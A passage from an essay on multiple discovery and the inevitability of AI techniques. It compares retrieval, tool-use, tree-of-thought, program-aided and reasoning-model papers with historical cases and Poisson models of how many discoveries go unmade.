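| Nov 2019 | kNN-LM (Khandelwal and colleagues, Stanford and Facebook) | Mixes next words from similar contexts into the model's prediction | General idea only |
| Feb 2020 | REALM (Guu and colleagues, Google) | Trains retriever and reader together; marks the answer in a passage | Mechanism, in part, with RAG |
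| Apr 2020 | SpanSeqGen (*AmbigQA*) | Feeds retrieved passages to a model that writes answers | Mechanism, in part, with RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder |
| May 2020 | RAG (Lewis and colleagues, Facebook, University College London and New York University) | Trains question encoder and writer together; passage vectors stay fixed | Mechanism, in part, with REALM and SpanSeqGen |
| Jul 2020 | Fusion-in-Decoder (Izacard and Grave, Facebook) | Encodes passages separately and combines them while writing | Mechanism, in part, with SpanSeqGen and RAG |
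| Jul 2021 | Search-engine dialogue (Komeili and colleagues, Facebook) | Writes a query, then reads the results and replies | Mechanism, in part, with Fusion-in-Decoder |
| Dec 2021 | WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues, OpenAI) | Operates a text browser; learns from demonstrations and preferences | Mechanism, in part, with LaMDA and GopherCite |
| Jan 2022 | LaMDA (Thoppilan and colleagues, Google) | Drafts a reply, queries a toolset and revises the draft | Mechanism, in part, with WebGPT; general idea with the tool users |
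| Mar 2022 | Prompting with search results (Lazaridou and colleagues, DeepMind) | Puts Google results in the prompt, without training | General idea with the other browsing systems |
| Mar 2022 | GopherCite (Menick and colleagues, DeepMind) | Reads Google results and answers with an exact quotation | Mechanism, in part, with WebGPT |
| May 2022 | MRKL (Karpas and colleagues, AI21 Labs) | Joins neural models to separate knowledge and reasoning modules | General idea with the other tool users |
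| May 2022 | TALM (Google) | Trains on its own successful tool calls | Mechanism, in part, with Toolformer |
| Oct 2022 | ReAct (Princeton and Google) | Alternates reasoning and actions, by prompting | General idea with the other tool users |
| Feb 2023 | Toolformer (Meta) | Trains on its own tool calls that help predict text | Mechanism, in part, with TALM |

As of 2026, retrieval and tool use are routine and have largely merged. *SoK* (2026) surveys "agentic" retrieval, in which the model decides what to look up and what to do next. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (2026) cites corrective, adaptive, graph-based and multimodal variants, all of which use the name RAG.

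### Multiples joined in hindsight

Historians and economists had met the same difficulty in older lists of multiples. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) concluded from 148 cases that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and do not depend on any single inventor. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that entries in such lists often name a class of inventions instead of one invention. Several people built steamboats, for example, but their designs differed. The historian Edward Constant later made a similar point about steam turbines and water wheels.

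Thomas Kuhn raised the problem for science in a 1959 paper, *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*. He named 12 pioneers of the principle that energy changes form but is never created or destroyed, and argued that they had not all discovered the same thing. James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces, while Hermann von Helmholtz derived a general law from mechanics. Physicists did not use the word "energy" for the conserved quantity until fairly late. Kuhn wrote that the pioneers had grasped "essential parts of the concept". People who already knew the finished law could see how these parts fitted together and describe them as one discovery made many times.

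Historians still disagree about who belongs on Kuhn's list of pioneers. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history-of-science meeting in July 2026, expands the list from 12 to 20 and arrives at an appreciably different set of factors to explain the discovery. This matters for arguments about inevitability because the supposed causes of a multiple discovery are whatever its discoverers had in common, which depends on who is counted as a discoverer.

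People also disagree about how much someone must understand about a thing to count as its discoverer. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 but took it for nitrous oxide, a gas he already knew, and a year later he thought it was a kind of purified air. *Scientific Discovery*, a philosophical paper that builds on Kuhn, distinguishes discovering that something exists from discovering what it is. It argues that accounts which play down either part credit people with discovery too readily.

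Kuhn's objection applies best to kNN-LM. It looks up next words in a table, while RAG reads passages. These are quite different operations, so later reviews are partly responsible for grouping the two together. The objection is weaker for the other retrieval papers. Lewis and colleagues compared their system with REALM three months after REALM appeared, and Izacard and Grave recognised RAG as closely related to their work within two months. But both groups could make these comparisons only because they had read the earlier papers, so the comparisons are evidence that the work was similar and also that it was not independent.

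Someone who believes that techniques would have come anyway can accept nearly all of this, because a different invention that does the same job is enough to keep the delay short. Any working steamboat could take a passenger upriver, and a company that wants a chatbot to answer from its own documents does not care whether the retriever and the model that writes the answer were trained together.

Schmookler's economics supports this reply. According to *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), he held that at any given level of scientific knowledge, an industry that wants more inventions can get them without paying a higher price for each. If he was right, when one inventor doesn't produce an invention that people want, others will. The 1974 article disputes that this holds equally in every industry, and argues that some inventions are more feasible than others. Retrieval fits the article's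 view. People had wanted question-answering machines for decades, but SpanSeqGen, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder all relied on pretrained text-generation models that were less than a year old.

### The level that matters for delay

Estimating the replacement delay means comparing working systems by what they can do and what they cost. Sharing a general idea is not enough, since Watson and DrQA used the same one years before RAG and neither could have taken RAG's place. The mechanisms don't have to be identical, because a quite different mechanism may serve just as well.

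Scores on Natural Questions, which are the percentage of answers that exactly match an accepted one, give a rough idea of how well the retrieval systems could replace one another. In 2019, a system using keyword retrieval scored 28.1 and ORQA scored 33.3. In 2020, REALM reached 40.4, SpanSeqGen 42.5, RAG 44.5 and Fusion-in-Decoder 51.4. RAG scored two points higher than SpanSeqGen, which had come out a month earlier, and the much better Fusion-in-Decoder followed two months later. If Izacard and Grave would have built Fusion-in-Decoder without RAG, then removing RAG would have left the field two points behind on this test for two months. We can't tell from the scores whether they would have, but SpanSeqGen had already shown the basic plan of giving retrieved passages to a model that writes.

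Components can be harder to replace than whole systems, because several systems may share them. SpanSeqGen, RAG and the best version of Fusion-in-Decoder for this test all used DPR or something very like it. When Lewis and colleagues replaced DPR with BM25, a keyword-matching formula from the 1990s, RAG's score on their development questions fell from 44.0 to 31.8. But Izacard and Grave report 44.1 for Fusion-in-Decoder with BM25, almost the same as RAG's test score with DPR, although their writing model was larger than RAG's. RAG would have been much weaker without DPR, but the field could have reached about the same score using Fusion-in-Decoder with BM25.

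A single test covers only part of what RAG can do. Lewis and colleagues also used it to check claims and write quiz questions, with little change to the design, and nobody had shown that SpanSeqGen could do the same. kNN-LM is missing from the comparison because Khandelwal and colleagues measured how well it predicts text, not how well it answers questions. It shares RAG's general idea, but the 2020 version was not a substitute for a question-answering system.

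The methods also differed in how much human-labelled data they needed. WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons between answers. LaMDA's training for tool use drew on 40,000 annotated turns of conversation. By March 2022, Lazaridou and colleagues could get useful answers from web search with a few examples in a prompt, so a group with access to a large model no longer needed a dataset to make it use a search engine. Their system could not browse like WebGPT, but it was an adequate substitute for a user who only wanted current facts.

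Fewer systems are substitutes for a user who wants to check the answer. LaMDA supports its claims with a web address, which leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. GopherCite supplies the sentence, and Menick and colleagues chose this design partly so that human raters could judge more quickly whether the evidence supports a claim. Among the five browsing systems, only WebGPT also collected quotations as evidence. One paper can therefore have two replacement delays, a short one for the ability to answer questions from the web and a longer one for answers that people can easily check. Developers of epistemic AI should estimate the two separately, because the short delay mostly determines how much they speed up general capabilities and the longer one determines much of the benefit they hope to bring.

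## When two discoveries are independent

Izacard and Grave had read the RAG paper by the time they posted Fusion-in-Decoder, so their work is poor evidence of what they would have built without it. The third step of the argument requires discoverers who worked independently, but people use "independent" for quite different situations. What a second discovery shows depends on how much its discoverers had already learned from the first, or from a source both groups shared.

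At one extreme, the second group copies the technique after reading the first group's paper, running its code or hearing the method described. Their version shows that other people can make the technique work, but it is no evidence that anyone else would have thought of it.

A group may instead know only that somebody has succeeded. It still has to work out the method, but knowing that one exists makes it less likely to give up or spend its money on something else. If it succeeds, that shows the method was within reach of people who were looking for it, but not whether they would have looked without the news.

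More often in machine learning, neither group knows about the other, but both have read the same papers and use the same models and test problems. Two such discoveries show that more than one group could take the last step, so the technique would have come out even if one of them had kept quiet. They are not evidence that the earlier steps, which both groups learned from other people, would have been found without those people.

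Matching discoveries are the strongest evidence when the groups were isolated from each other. If they shared no recent papers, tools or acquaintances and still found the same technique, its discovery did not depend on any one recent publication.

### Papers posted days apart

Long posted the Sudoku version of tree-of-thought on 15 May 2023, and Yao and colleagues posted theirs on 17 May. Copying is very unlikely because Yao's group began its experiments on 5 May, ten days before Long's paper was public.

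A week later, on 24 May, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, proposed a third method, RAP. It asks the language model to predict the situation that each step would lead to, such as how a set of toy blocks would stand after a move. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then decides which line of reasoning to extend. In situation s, it picks the step a with the highest value of

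Q(s,a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(c))

Here Q(s,a) is the expected reward from the step, N(s) and N(c) are the numbers of visits to the present situation and the one that follows, and w is a weight. The second term is large for steps the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on a step that only looked good at first. On block-stacking problems of two to six steps, RAP succeeded 64% of the time on average, while chain-of-thought prompting almost always failed.

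Yao's group and Hao's group each describe the other's work as concurrent. Yao's group must have added its remark in a revision, because Hao's paper, RAP, was not yet public when they first posted. Long's paper was also public by the time of that revision, and they still did not cite it. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a group had not seen a paper, and the dates of the experiments are better evidence.

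The three groups had read much of the same work. All three cite chain-of-thought prompting and the practice of sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer. They also all cite Reflexion, a method from earlier in 2023 in which a model criticises its own attempts. Yao's and Hao's groups both cite a 2022 system for mathematical word problems that, according to Hao and colleagues, already used Monte Carlo tree search. Searching a tree of partial solutions is a much older idea, which Yao and colleagues trace to work by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon in the 1950s.

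Models had only recently become good enough to make the search worthwhile. The method of Yao and colleagues solved 19% of their Game of 24 problems with GPT-3.5 and 74% with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The arrival of stronger models probably explains the timing better than anything the groups had in common.

Two papers from November 2022 are closer to a true duplicate. *PAL*, by Luyu Gao and colleagues, appeared on 18 November, and *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, appeared on 22 November. Language models are unreliable at arithmetic, so in both methods the model writes a short Python program that sets out the steps of a word problem, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program and returns the answer. Both methods were tested with OpenAI's code-writing model Codex on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. PAL solved 72.0% of them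 and Program of Thoughts solved 71.6%.

Gao and colleagues wrote that Chen and colleagues' preprint came "shortly after" theirs and was "conceptually similar". Chen and colleagues wrote that PAL appeared "at the same time as ours", but elsewhere they call it "more recent", although it was four days older, so such remarks need checking against the posting dates. Four days would have been a very short time to read PAL and then test a version of it on eight sets of problems, as Chen and colleagues did.

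*PAL* also records that the Google team behind the PaLM language model had earlier tried having it write Python for GSM8K, and got worse results than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. So at least three groups had the idea, which supports the view that it was likely to occur to researchers at the time, but it improved results only with a model that was good at code. In Gao and colleagues' own experiments, PAL did worse than chain-of-thought prompting when it used an early GPT-3 model that was weak at code. When Chen and colleagues replaced Codex with two versions of CodeGen, a freely available code model, their score on GSM8K fell to 8.2% and 12.7%.

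A little arithmetic shows what a pair like this leaves open. Suppose that a precursor such as Codex becomes available with probability q, that n groups then work on the problem, and that each of them finds the technique with probability p. If the groups do not influence one another, the chance that at least one finds it is

q × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

With five groups and p = 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.97, and removing one group lowers it only to 0.94. Two discoveries within four days are evidence that p and n are fairly high, and so that neither group was indispensable. They aren't evidence about q, because both happened in a world that already had Codex. If q were 0.3, the technique would have had a 29% chance of appearing, however many groups found it once the precursor existed. Other companies were also training code models, which is separate evidence that q was probably high for Codex.

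### Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero

Preprints circulate so quickly that two groups seldom work for long without a chance to read each other. In 2017, a slow journal provided a better test. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, taught a program to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their method, Expert Iteration, pairs a slow "expert", which searches ahead through possible moves, with a fast "apprentice", a neural network that suggests a move at a glance. It repeats two steps:

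1. The expert searches from many positions, and the apprentice learns to imitate its choices.
2. The improved apprentice steers the expert towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

For each move a in position s, the apprentice's target is n(s,a)/n(s), the share of the search's visits that went to that move, so it learns when two moves are almost equally good as well as which move is best. Starting with only the rules of Hex, the program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both were allowed 10,000 search steps per move.

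DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go with the same loop and the same kind of target, though it used about 100,000 times as much computation in training. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) calls the two algorithms very similar, and suggests that the idea of alternating search and learning goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in a 1967 paper.

The dates make copying unlikely, since neither group could have learned the basic loop from the other's paper. DeepMind submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper to *Nature* in April 2017, Anthony's group posted the first version of Expert Iteration in May, and *Nature* published AlphaGo Zero in October. The evidence of independence is weaker for one component, a network that estimates who is winning. The first version of Expert Iteration had only a network that suggests moves. Anthony and colleagues say they developed the second network before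 AlphaGo Zero came out, but they published it afterwards, so readers have to rely on their account.

Both programs also built on the original AlphaGo, which DeepMind published in 2016. It combined neural networks with tree search and beat a human champion. Anthony and colleagues cite the AlphaGo paper throughout. They sampled their training positions in a similar way, compared their method with AlphaGo's training algorithm, and used AlphaGo's way of combining a network's estimate with the results of simulated games. Their work was therefore independent of AlphaGo Zero, but it still relied on DeepMind's earlier research. If DeepMind had kept AlphaGo Zero secret, the loop would still have been public. If it had also kept the 2016 paper secret, Anthony's group would have lost a good part of its starting point.

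### What an announcement gives away

The most commercially important recent case is the reasoning model, a language model trained further to produce long chains of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the method. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, from two Chinese companies, followed in the same week of January 2025, and both companies described their training methods. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, a newsletter article on the pair, credits o1 with pioneering the approach.

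The approach they share is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the most detail. The company's first experiment, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary pretrained model. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning first. A simple program gave every answer a reward r for getting the right result and for keeping to the required format. The training procedure then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

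A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one A = −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

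DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning because they suspected the examples would hold the model back. Over 10,400 training steps, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the finished model, R1, they started with a few thousand examples, mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

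The two companies could have got the main ingredients from OpenAI's announcement, which described large-scale reinforcement learning and a long chain of thought. OpenAI also reported that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. It left out the algorithm, the rewards and the training data, and users of o1 saw only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Even so, the news was valuable. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) states that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models "has not produced competitive results". A company that knew only the public literature had some reason to think the approach was a poor investment. After September 2024, it knew the approach could work if somebody got the details right. Knowing this matters more when each attempt takes a lot of computing time than when a researcher can test an idea in an afternoon.

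By September, however, DeepSeek had already published the group-comparison algorithm, in an early 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, and rumours that OpenAI was training a model of this kind had circulated for about a year. A preview version of R1 came out in November 2024, as *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes, only about two months after o1. DeepSeek may already have been working on a similar model, or it may have changed direction quickly when it heard about o1, and the dates are consistent with both.

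Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) recounts media reports that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it did not publish the training data that would let others check. Indirect influence is harder to exclude, since any model trained on recent web pages will have been trained on some text that other companies' models generated.

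R1 and Kimi k1.5 were very probably independent of each other, because nobody trains such a model in a few days. But both teams worked after o1, so their results are good evidence that several companies could find a method once they knew one existed, and much weaker evidence that any of them would have pursued it without o1's example. They also may not have found the same method as OpenAI. After R1's release, Synthesis AI, which blogged about the many attempts to replicate o1, wrote that outsiders still did not really know how o1 worked.

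Later reasoning models are even weaker evidence of independent discovery. The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to that point might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another". As with RLHF, once the method was published, it was no longer possible to see who would have developed it independently.

### Contact that leaves no citation

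Researchers also talk to one another, and reference lists do not record those conversations. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, tried to measure the effect of such contact. They used attendance records from a group that sets technical standards for mobile phones, covering 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010 and 939 participants from 53 firms. Because firms in this industry patent almost everything they contribute, Kang and Bekkers could compare pairs of patents from different firms.

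One study of patents separated the effects of common information and personal contact on parallel invention. The measure of common information was whether firms filed both patents in a pair after the same meeting, whose documents went to every member. The measure of contact was whether inventors of both patents had attended that meeting. Both were associated with more frequent parallel invention, and contact had the stronger effect. It raised the likelihood of similar inventions by a factor of up to about five, to as much as 2.3%.

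The study cannot show that conversation caused all of this. Engineers who attend the same meeting are also likely to share a speciality, and Kang and Bekkers had to assume that people in the same room talked to each other. But the result is a reason for caution when counting duplicates in machine learning. Researchers from rival labs attend the same conferences and often change employers, so some discoveries that look independent will have started in the same conversation.

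It is hard to settle afterwards whether two discoveries were independent. In an invented example, a company announces that its AI agents have solved a well-known mathematics problem after four days of work. An outside mathematician says the company took up the approach after hearing of the mathematician's own unpublished work. The company denies having seen that work.

These statements could both be true, because a person can hear that a rival is making progress with an approach without seeing any of the work. If that happened, the argument would be over how much a hint matters; otherwise, the two efforts are an ordinary case of multiple independent discovery.

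Dates help less here than they did with tree-of-thought. Yao and colleagues' experiments are evidence of independence because they began before Long's paper was public. But when the work takes only four days, a team could start after hearing a rumour and still publish first. Better evidence would be a record of when the company chose the problem and the approach, and what instructions it gave the agents. The company itself would hold most of those records.

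Discoveries by two language models may be less independent than discoveries by two human mathematicians, even if the companies that run the models have no contact. The models may have learned from nearly the same text, while the mathematicians have at least read different books and had different teachers. If both models made the same discovery, it would therefore be weaker evidence that different starting points lead to it.

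### Rivals who could not read each other

Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of how the First World War split international science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences between the two sides largely stopped. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

If discoveries came whenever the field was ready for them, the two sides should have kept producing similar work. To test this, Iaria and colleagues translated the titles of scientific papers into English and statistically scored how similar their topics were. They compared each paper with the five most similar titles from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to work from Germany and its allies as to other American work. During the war, similarity across enemy lines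 fell year after year relative to similarity within each side. The two sides stopped drifting apart after the war, but they did not fully converge again.

Titles show what people worked on, not whether they made the same discoveries. The war also gave each side its own urgent problems, so lost communication may not explain all of the drift. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that the state of knowledge dictates the next discovery, because the two camps began with the same literature in 1914 and their work was diverging within a few years.

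The Cold War lasted much longer. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Kolmogorov began producing major results in probability in the 1930s and gathered a school of gifted students in Moscow, including Vladimir Arnold. Borjas and Doran, whose study Clancy also describes, found that American mathematicians did far less work in this school's fields than the size of their community would suggest. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

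There is also evidence on the other side. In papers from 1971 and 1973, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently founded the theory of NP-completeness, which explains why thousands of hard computing problems are equivalent. Clancy also points out that the end of Soviet isolation did not obviously transform American mathematics, since the number of papers and the citations they received changed little. That would make sense if each side had missed many particular results but found others that were about as useful. Someone worried about a particular AI technique would then need to ask whether its substitutes would be as useful and as dangerous.

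Public-key cryptography is the closest historical parallel to a lab that keeps a method to itself. Older ciphers require both parties to share a secret key before they can communicate. In a public-key system, anyone can lock a message with a key the recipient has published, but only the recipient holds the separate key that unlocks it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical scheme in 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and Malcolm Williamson soon added a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key. GCHQ kept all of this work classified until 1997.

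Outside researchers found the same things without help. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a way to agree on keys in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, which is essentially Cocks's scheme. So GCHQ's secrecy delayed the public's access to the technique by only a few years. This is much better evidence than two preprints from the same week, because the outside researchers had no access to GCHQ's work. But it is a single case, and a selected one. GCHQ could disclose its work in 1997 because the same techniques had long been public. An agency has no reason to disclose a discovery that nobody outside has made.

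GCHQ's secrecy also removed only one contributor from a field where others went on publishing. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman began their search after reading Diffie and Hellman, who had explained what a public-key cipher would have to do but had no practical example of one. They invented RSA independently of Cocks, but they depended on the open literature. RSA therefore shows that a technique can arrive even if one group keeps it secret, but not that it would have arrived if nobody had published. If Diffie and Hellman had also worked in secret, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman would have had to think of the problem themselves.

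## Whether repeated discovery shows that a discovery was inevitable

Two independent discoveries of a technique show that both groups were able to find it. Calling the technique inevitable is a stronger claim, that somebody would have found it even if neither group had existed. Merton believed this of nearly all scientific discoveries. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 proposal that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. On this view, most singletons are forestalled multiples, meaning that other people were also on their way to making the same discovery.

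Merton's best evidence comes from discoveries that other scientists never heard about. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English physicist and chemist, left most of his work on electricity unpublished. James Clerk Maxwell's 1879 edition of the papers showed that Cavendish had anticipated Coulomb's law of the force between electric charges and had come close to Ohm's law relating current to voltage. Coulomb and Ohm had found their laws without knowing about his work. If Cavendish had published, each law would probably look like a single discovery today, because Coulomb and Ohm would have read about it.

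Because of a selection effect, old notebooks tend to supply examples that support Merton's thesis and rarely examples against it. A historian can recognise an entry in Cavendish's notes as a discovery because later physicists found the same thing. An entry that matched nothing in later physics would probably look like a mistake or an abandoned calculation.

Merton also noted that scientists keep early work secret, publish too soon and fight over priority, which makes sense if they believe that others are close behind. Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. Some scientists also drop their work when they see a rival. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard recalled abandoning a set of questions because several other authors had started on them. No catalogue of multiples includes such abandoned work. But hurrying is weak evidence that rivals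 exist. According to estimates in Clancy's review, most scientists lose a race at some point in their careers but only about one project in 20 has a rival, so anyone who has lost once has good reason to hurry on every project.

The thesis is also hard to refute. If two people make a discovery, it is a multiple, and if only one does, Merton can reply that the others were forestalled. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a commenter suspected that some apparent singletons had close competitors who "never quite got a chance to publish", but admitted to not knowing the cases well enough to be confident. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 2026) describes critics who object that the theory does not account for singletons at all.

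The thesis needs a time limit to be testable. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, but few people noticed them until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reached similar results in 1900. The rediscovery supports Merton if the limit is 34 years or more, but counts against him if it is ten. *What's in a name?*, which traces the rediscovery of an idea in biochemistry, raises the same difficulty. If a discovery becomes inevitable once enough knowledge has accumulated, it is unclear why decades sometimes separate the first discoverer from the second. Knowing only that somebody would eventually have found a method is almost useless to a group deciding whether to publish it.

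Merton was more careful in 1963, when he wrote that inevitability holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough investigators must be paying attention to the problem. He conceded that nobody knew how many were enough. He warned that a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" if funders, to avoid duplication, paid only one group per problem.

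### How many discoveries nobody makes

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to quantify repeated discovery. In his analogy, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, and each apple is a possible discovery. Several people reach for some apples, one person reaches for others, and nobody reaches for the rest. The untouched apples are what Simonton calls nulltons, possible discoveries that nobody makes.

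If possible discoveries have on average m independent discoverers, and chance alone decides who finds what, the share with exactly k discoverers is

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. Setting k = 0 gives e^(−m), the share that nobody finds. In Price's orchard m = 1, so 37% of the apples stay on the tree, 37% are grabbed by one person and 26% by more than one.

The model gives 264 apples with more than one hand on them, which happens to be the number of multiples Merton and Barber had collected. Of their cases, 179 had two discoverers (the model predicts 184), 51 had three (61), 17 had four (15), 6 had five (3) and 11 had six or more (about 1). Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his papers with summaries, that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in this collection and in that of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded in 1978 that progress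 in science and technology is largely indeterminate, and in 1986 that a possible discovery has a chance of over one third of being a nullton, a discovery that no one makes.

Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, also uses this result to argue for inevitability. He takes Simonton's Poisson curve as a sign that discoverers are interchangeable, as one would expect if the invention "just had to happen". But the fit concerns who makes a discovery, and whether anyone does depends on the curve's mean, m. Chance would decide who the discoverers were whether m was 5 or 1, but fewer than 1% of possible discoveries would go unmade with m = 5, compared with more than a third with m = 1.

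The calculation also runs backwards. Nobody can observe the nulltons, but among the discoveries that somebody does make, the share with more than one discoverer is

1 − m / (e^m − 1)

For Potter's famous inventions, that share was 38% on his stricter count and 55% on his looser one. The table shows which values of m would produce these shares. It also includes a rate of 2.5%, the middle of the range Clancy finds plausible for one scientific field.

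| Multiples among discoveries made | m | No discoverer | One discoverer | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Clancy's range) | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 38% (Potter, stricter count) | 0.89 | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| 42% (Price's orchard) | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 55% (Potter, looser count) | 1.44 | 24% | 34% | 42% |

So under this model, even if more than half of all important inventions were multiples, people would have missed about a quarter of the inventions they could have made. Luck can still have a large effect on what gets invented, even when many inventions are made more than once.

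### What the estimate assumes

The model gives every possible discovery the same chance, which is clearly false. Suppose instead that 10.6% of possible inventions are easy, with an average of two discoverers each, and that the rest are hard, with an average of 0.1. Among the inventions that somebody makes, 38% are still multiples, as in Potter's stricter count. But 82% of all possible inventions go unmade, compared with 41% in the equal-chance model, while people make 86% of the easy ones. One could add any number of inventions with almost no chance of being made to the hard group without visibly changing the record. A researcher who says that others would soon find a method is claiming that it belongs to the easy group, and an average over all inventions does little to show whether it does.

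The data contain signs of such differences. Li and colleagues examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's, Simonton's and the protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. They found more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. Merton's collection, for example, has 11 cases with six or more discoverers, where the model predicts about one. A few very easy or very popular discoveries would produce this pattern while barely changing the counts for two and three discoverers, which dominate Simonton's fit.

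The second assumption, that everyone searches for a fixed period whatever the others do, is false because publication ends the search. In the blog post *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?*, Lipton (2011) notes that a second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread. If other researchers would find a result at an average rate of λ per year, and the news takes u years to reach them, the chance of an independent second discovery is 1 − e^(−λu).

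In an invented example, the rest of a field would find a technique at an average rate of once every two years, and a preprint reaches everyone within a month. The chance that a second group finds the technique independently before the preprint reaches it is then only 4%. Yet without the first group, the chance that somebody would have found the technique within ten years is over 99%. In such a field, forestalled multiples, which others would have found if the first group had not published, could be the usual case. A true singleton, which nobody else would have found for 50 years, would look almost the same in the record, because both would usually show a single discoverer.

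The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tried to account for communication by using a version of the model in which each discovery makes another less likely. Simonton re-estimated the effect from three collections and found that it was small and in the opposite direction, with each discovery making another slightly more likely. This looks like evidence against widespread forestalling, but differences in how easy discoveries are to make could be masking it, because something that one person has found is more likely to be easy.

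Counting over a fixed period also means that "never" is only "not by the end of that period". An invention that nobody had made by 1970 may have appeared in 1990. If chances stayed constant, doubling the period would double m, and the 41% from Potter's stricter count would fall to 17%. The 95% in the first row of the table similarly comes from studies that look for repetition over short periods, so people may make many of the missing discoveries later.

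Finally, the model depends on a complete record. Overlooked co-discoverers make m look too small and nulltons too common. Simonton thought the historical collections greatly undercount multiples, especially those with few discoverers. Overlooked singletons have the opposite effect, and there are probably many of them among ordinary inventions.

Simonton then ran six computer simulations to test how much the details matter. All started from the same random mechanism, but successive versions allowed the supply of discoveries to run out, let scientists hear about each other's successes and failures, and varied the chance of success. The simulations produced the same distribution of discoveries with two, three or more discoverers, but different numbers of nulltons. A catalogue of multiples, however large, therefore cannot confirm either Simonton's estimate that over one third of discoveries go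 unmade or Merton's belief that nearly everything gets found.

It applies to Li and colleagues too, who conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. They used a citation measure called the disruption index,

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

where N_i is the number of later papers citing a paper but none of its references, N_j the number citing both, and N_k the number citing only the references. A high score suggests that the paper has displaced the work it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with D above 0.2 and treated those that displaced the same earlier paper as versions of one breakthrough.

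Their collection has no information about breakthroughs that did not happen. Kim and colleagues show that a single missing citation can move the index from −1 to 1, and that the index can hide simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites the other. One of Li and colleagues' main examples is also weak. They present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's group before he and Crick built their model.

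### Inevitable under which conditions

Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The answer may well be yes, but they took the railroad and electric motors as given. A discovery can be nearly certain once the right conditions exist, even if those conditions arose by luck.

*Creativity in Science* (Simonton, 2004) recounts an informal experiment by the psychologist Herbert Simon that shows how much the conditions can contribute to a discovery. Over lunch, Simon told eight colleagues who were good at applied mathematics that he had data following one kind of curve for large values and another for small ones, and asked for a single smooth formula that fitted both. Five of them answered within minutes, unknowingly reproducing Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, which helped to found quantum physics. The formula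 was easy to find once Simon had picked out the relevant data and told them that one formula might cover everything. Not all of Planck's colleagues in 1900 were looking at the problem in that form.

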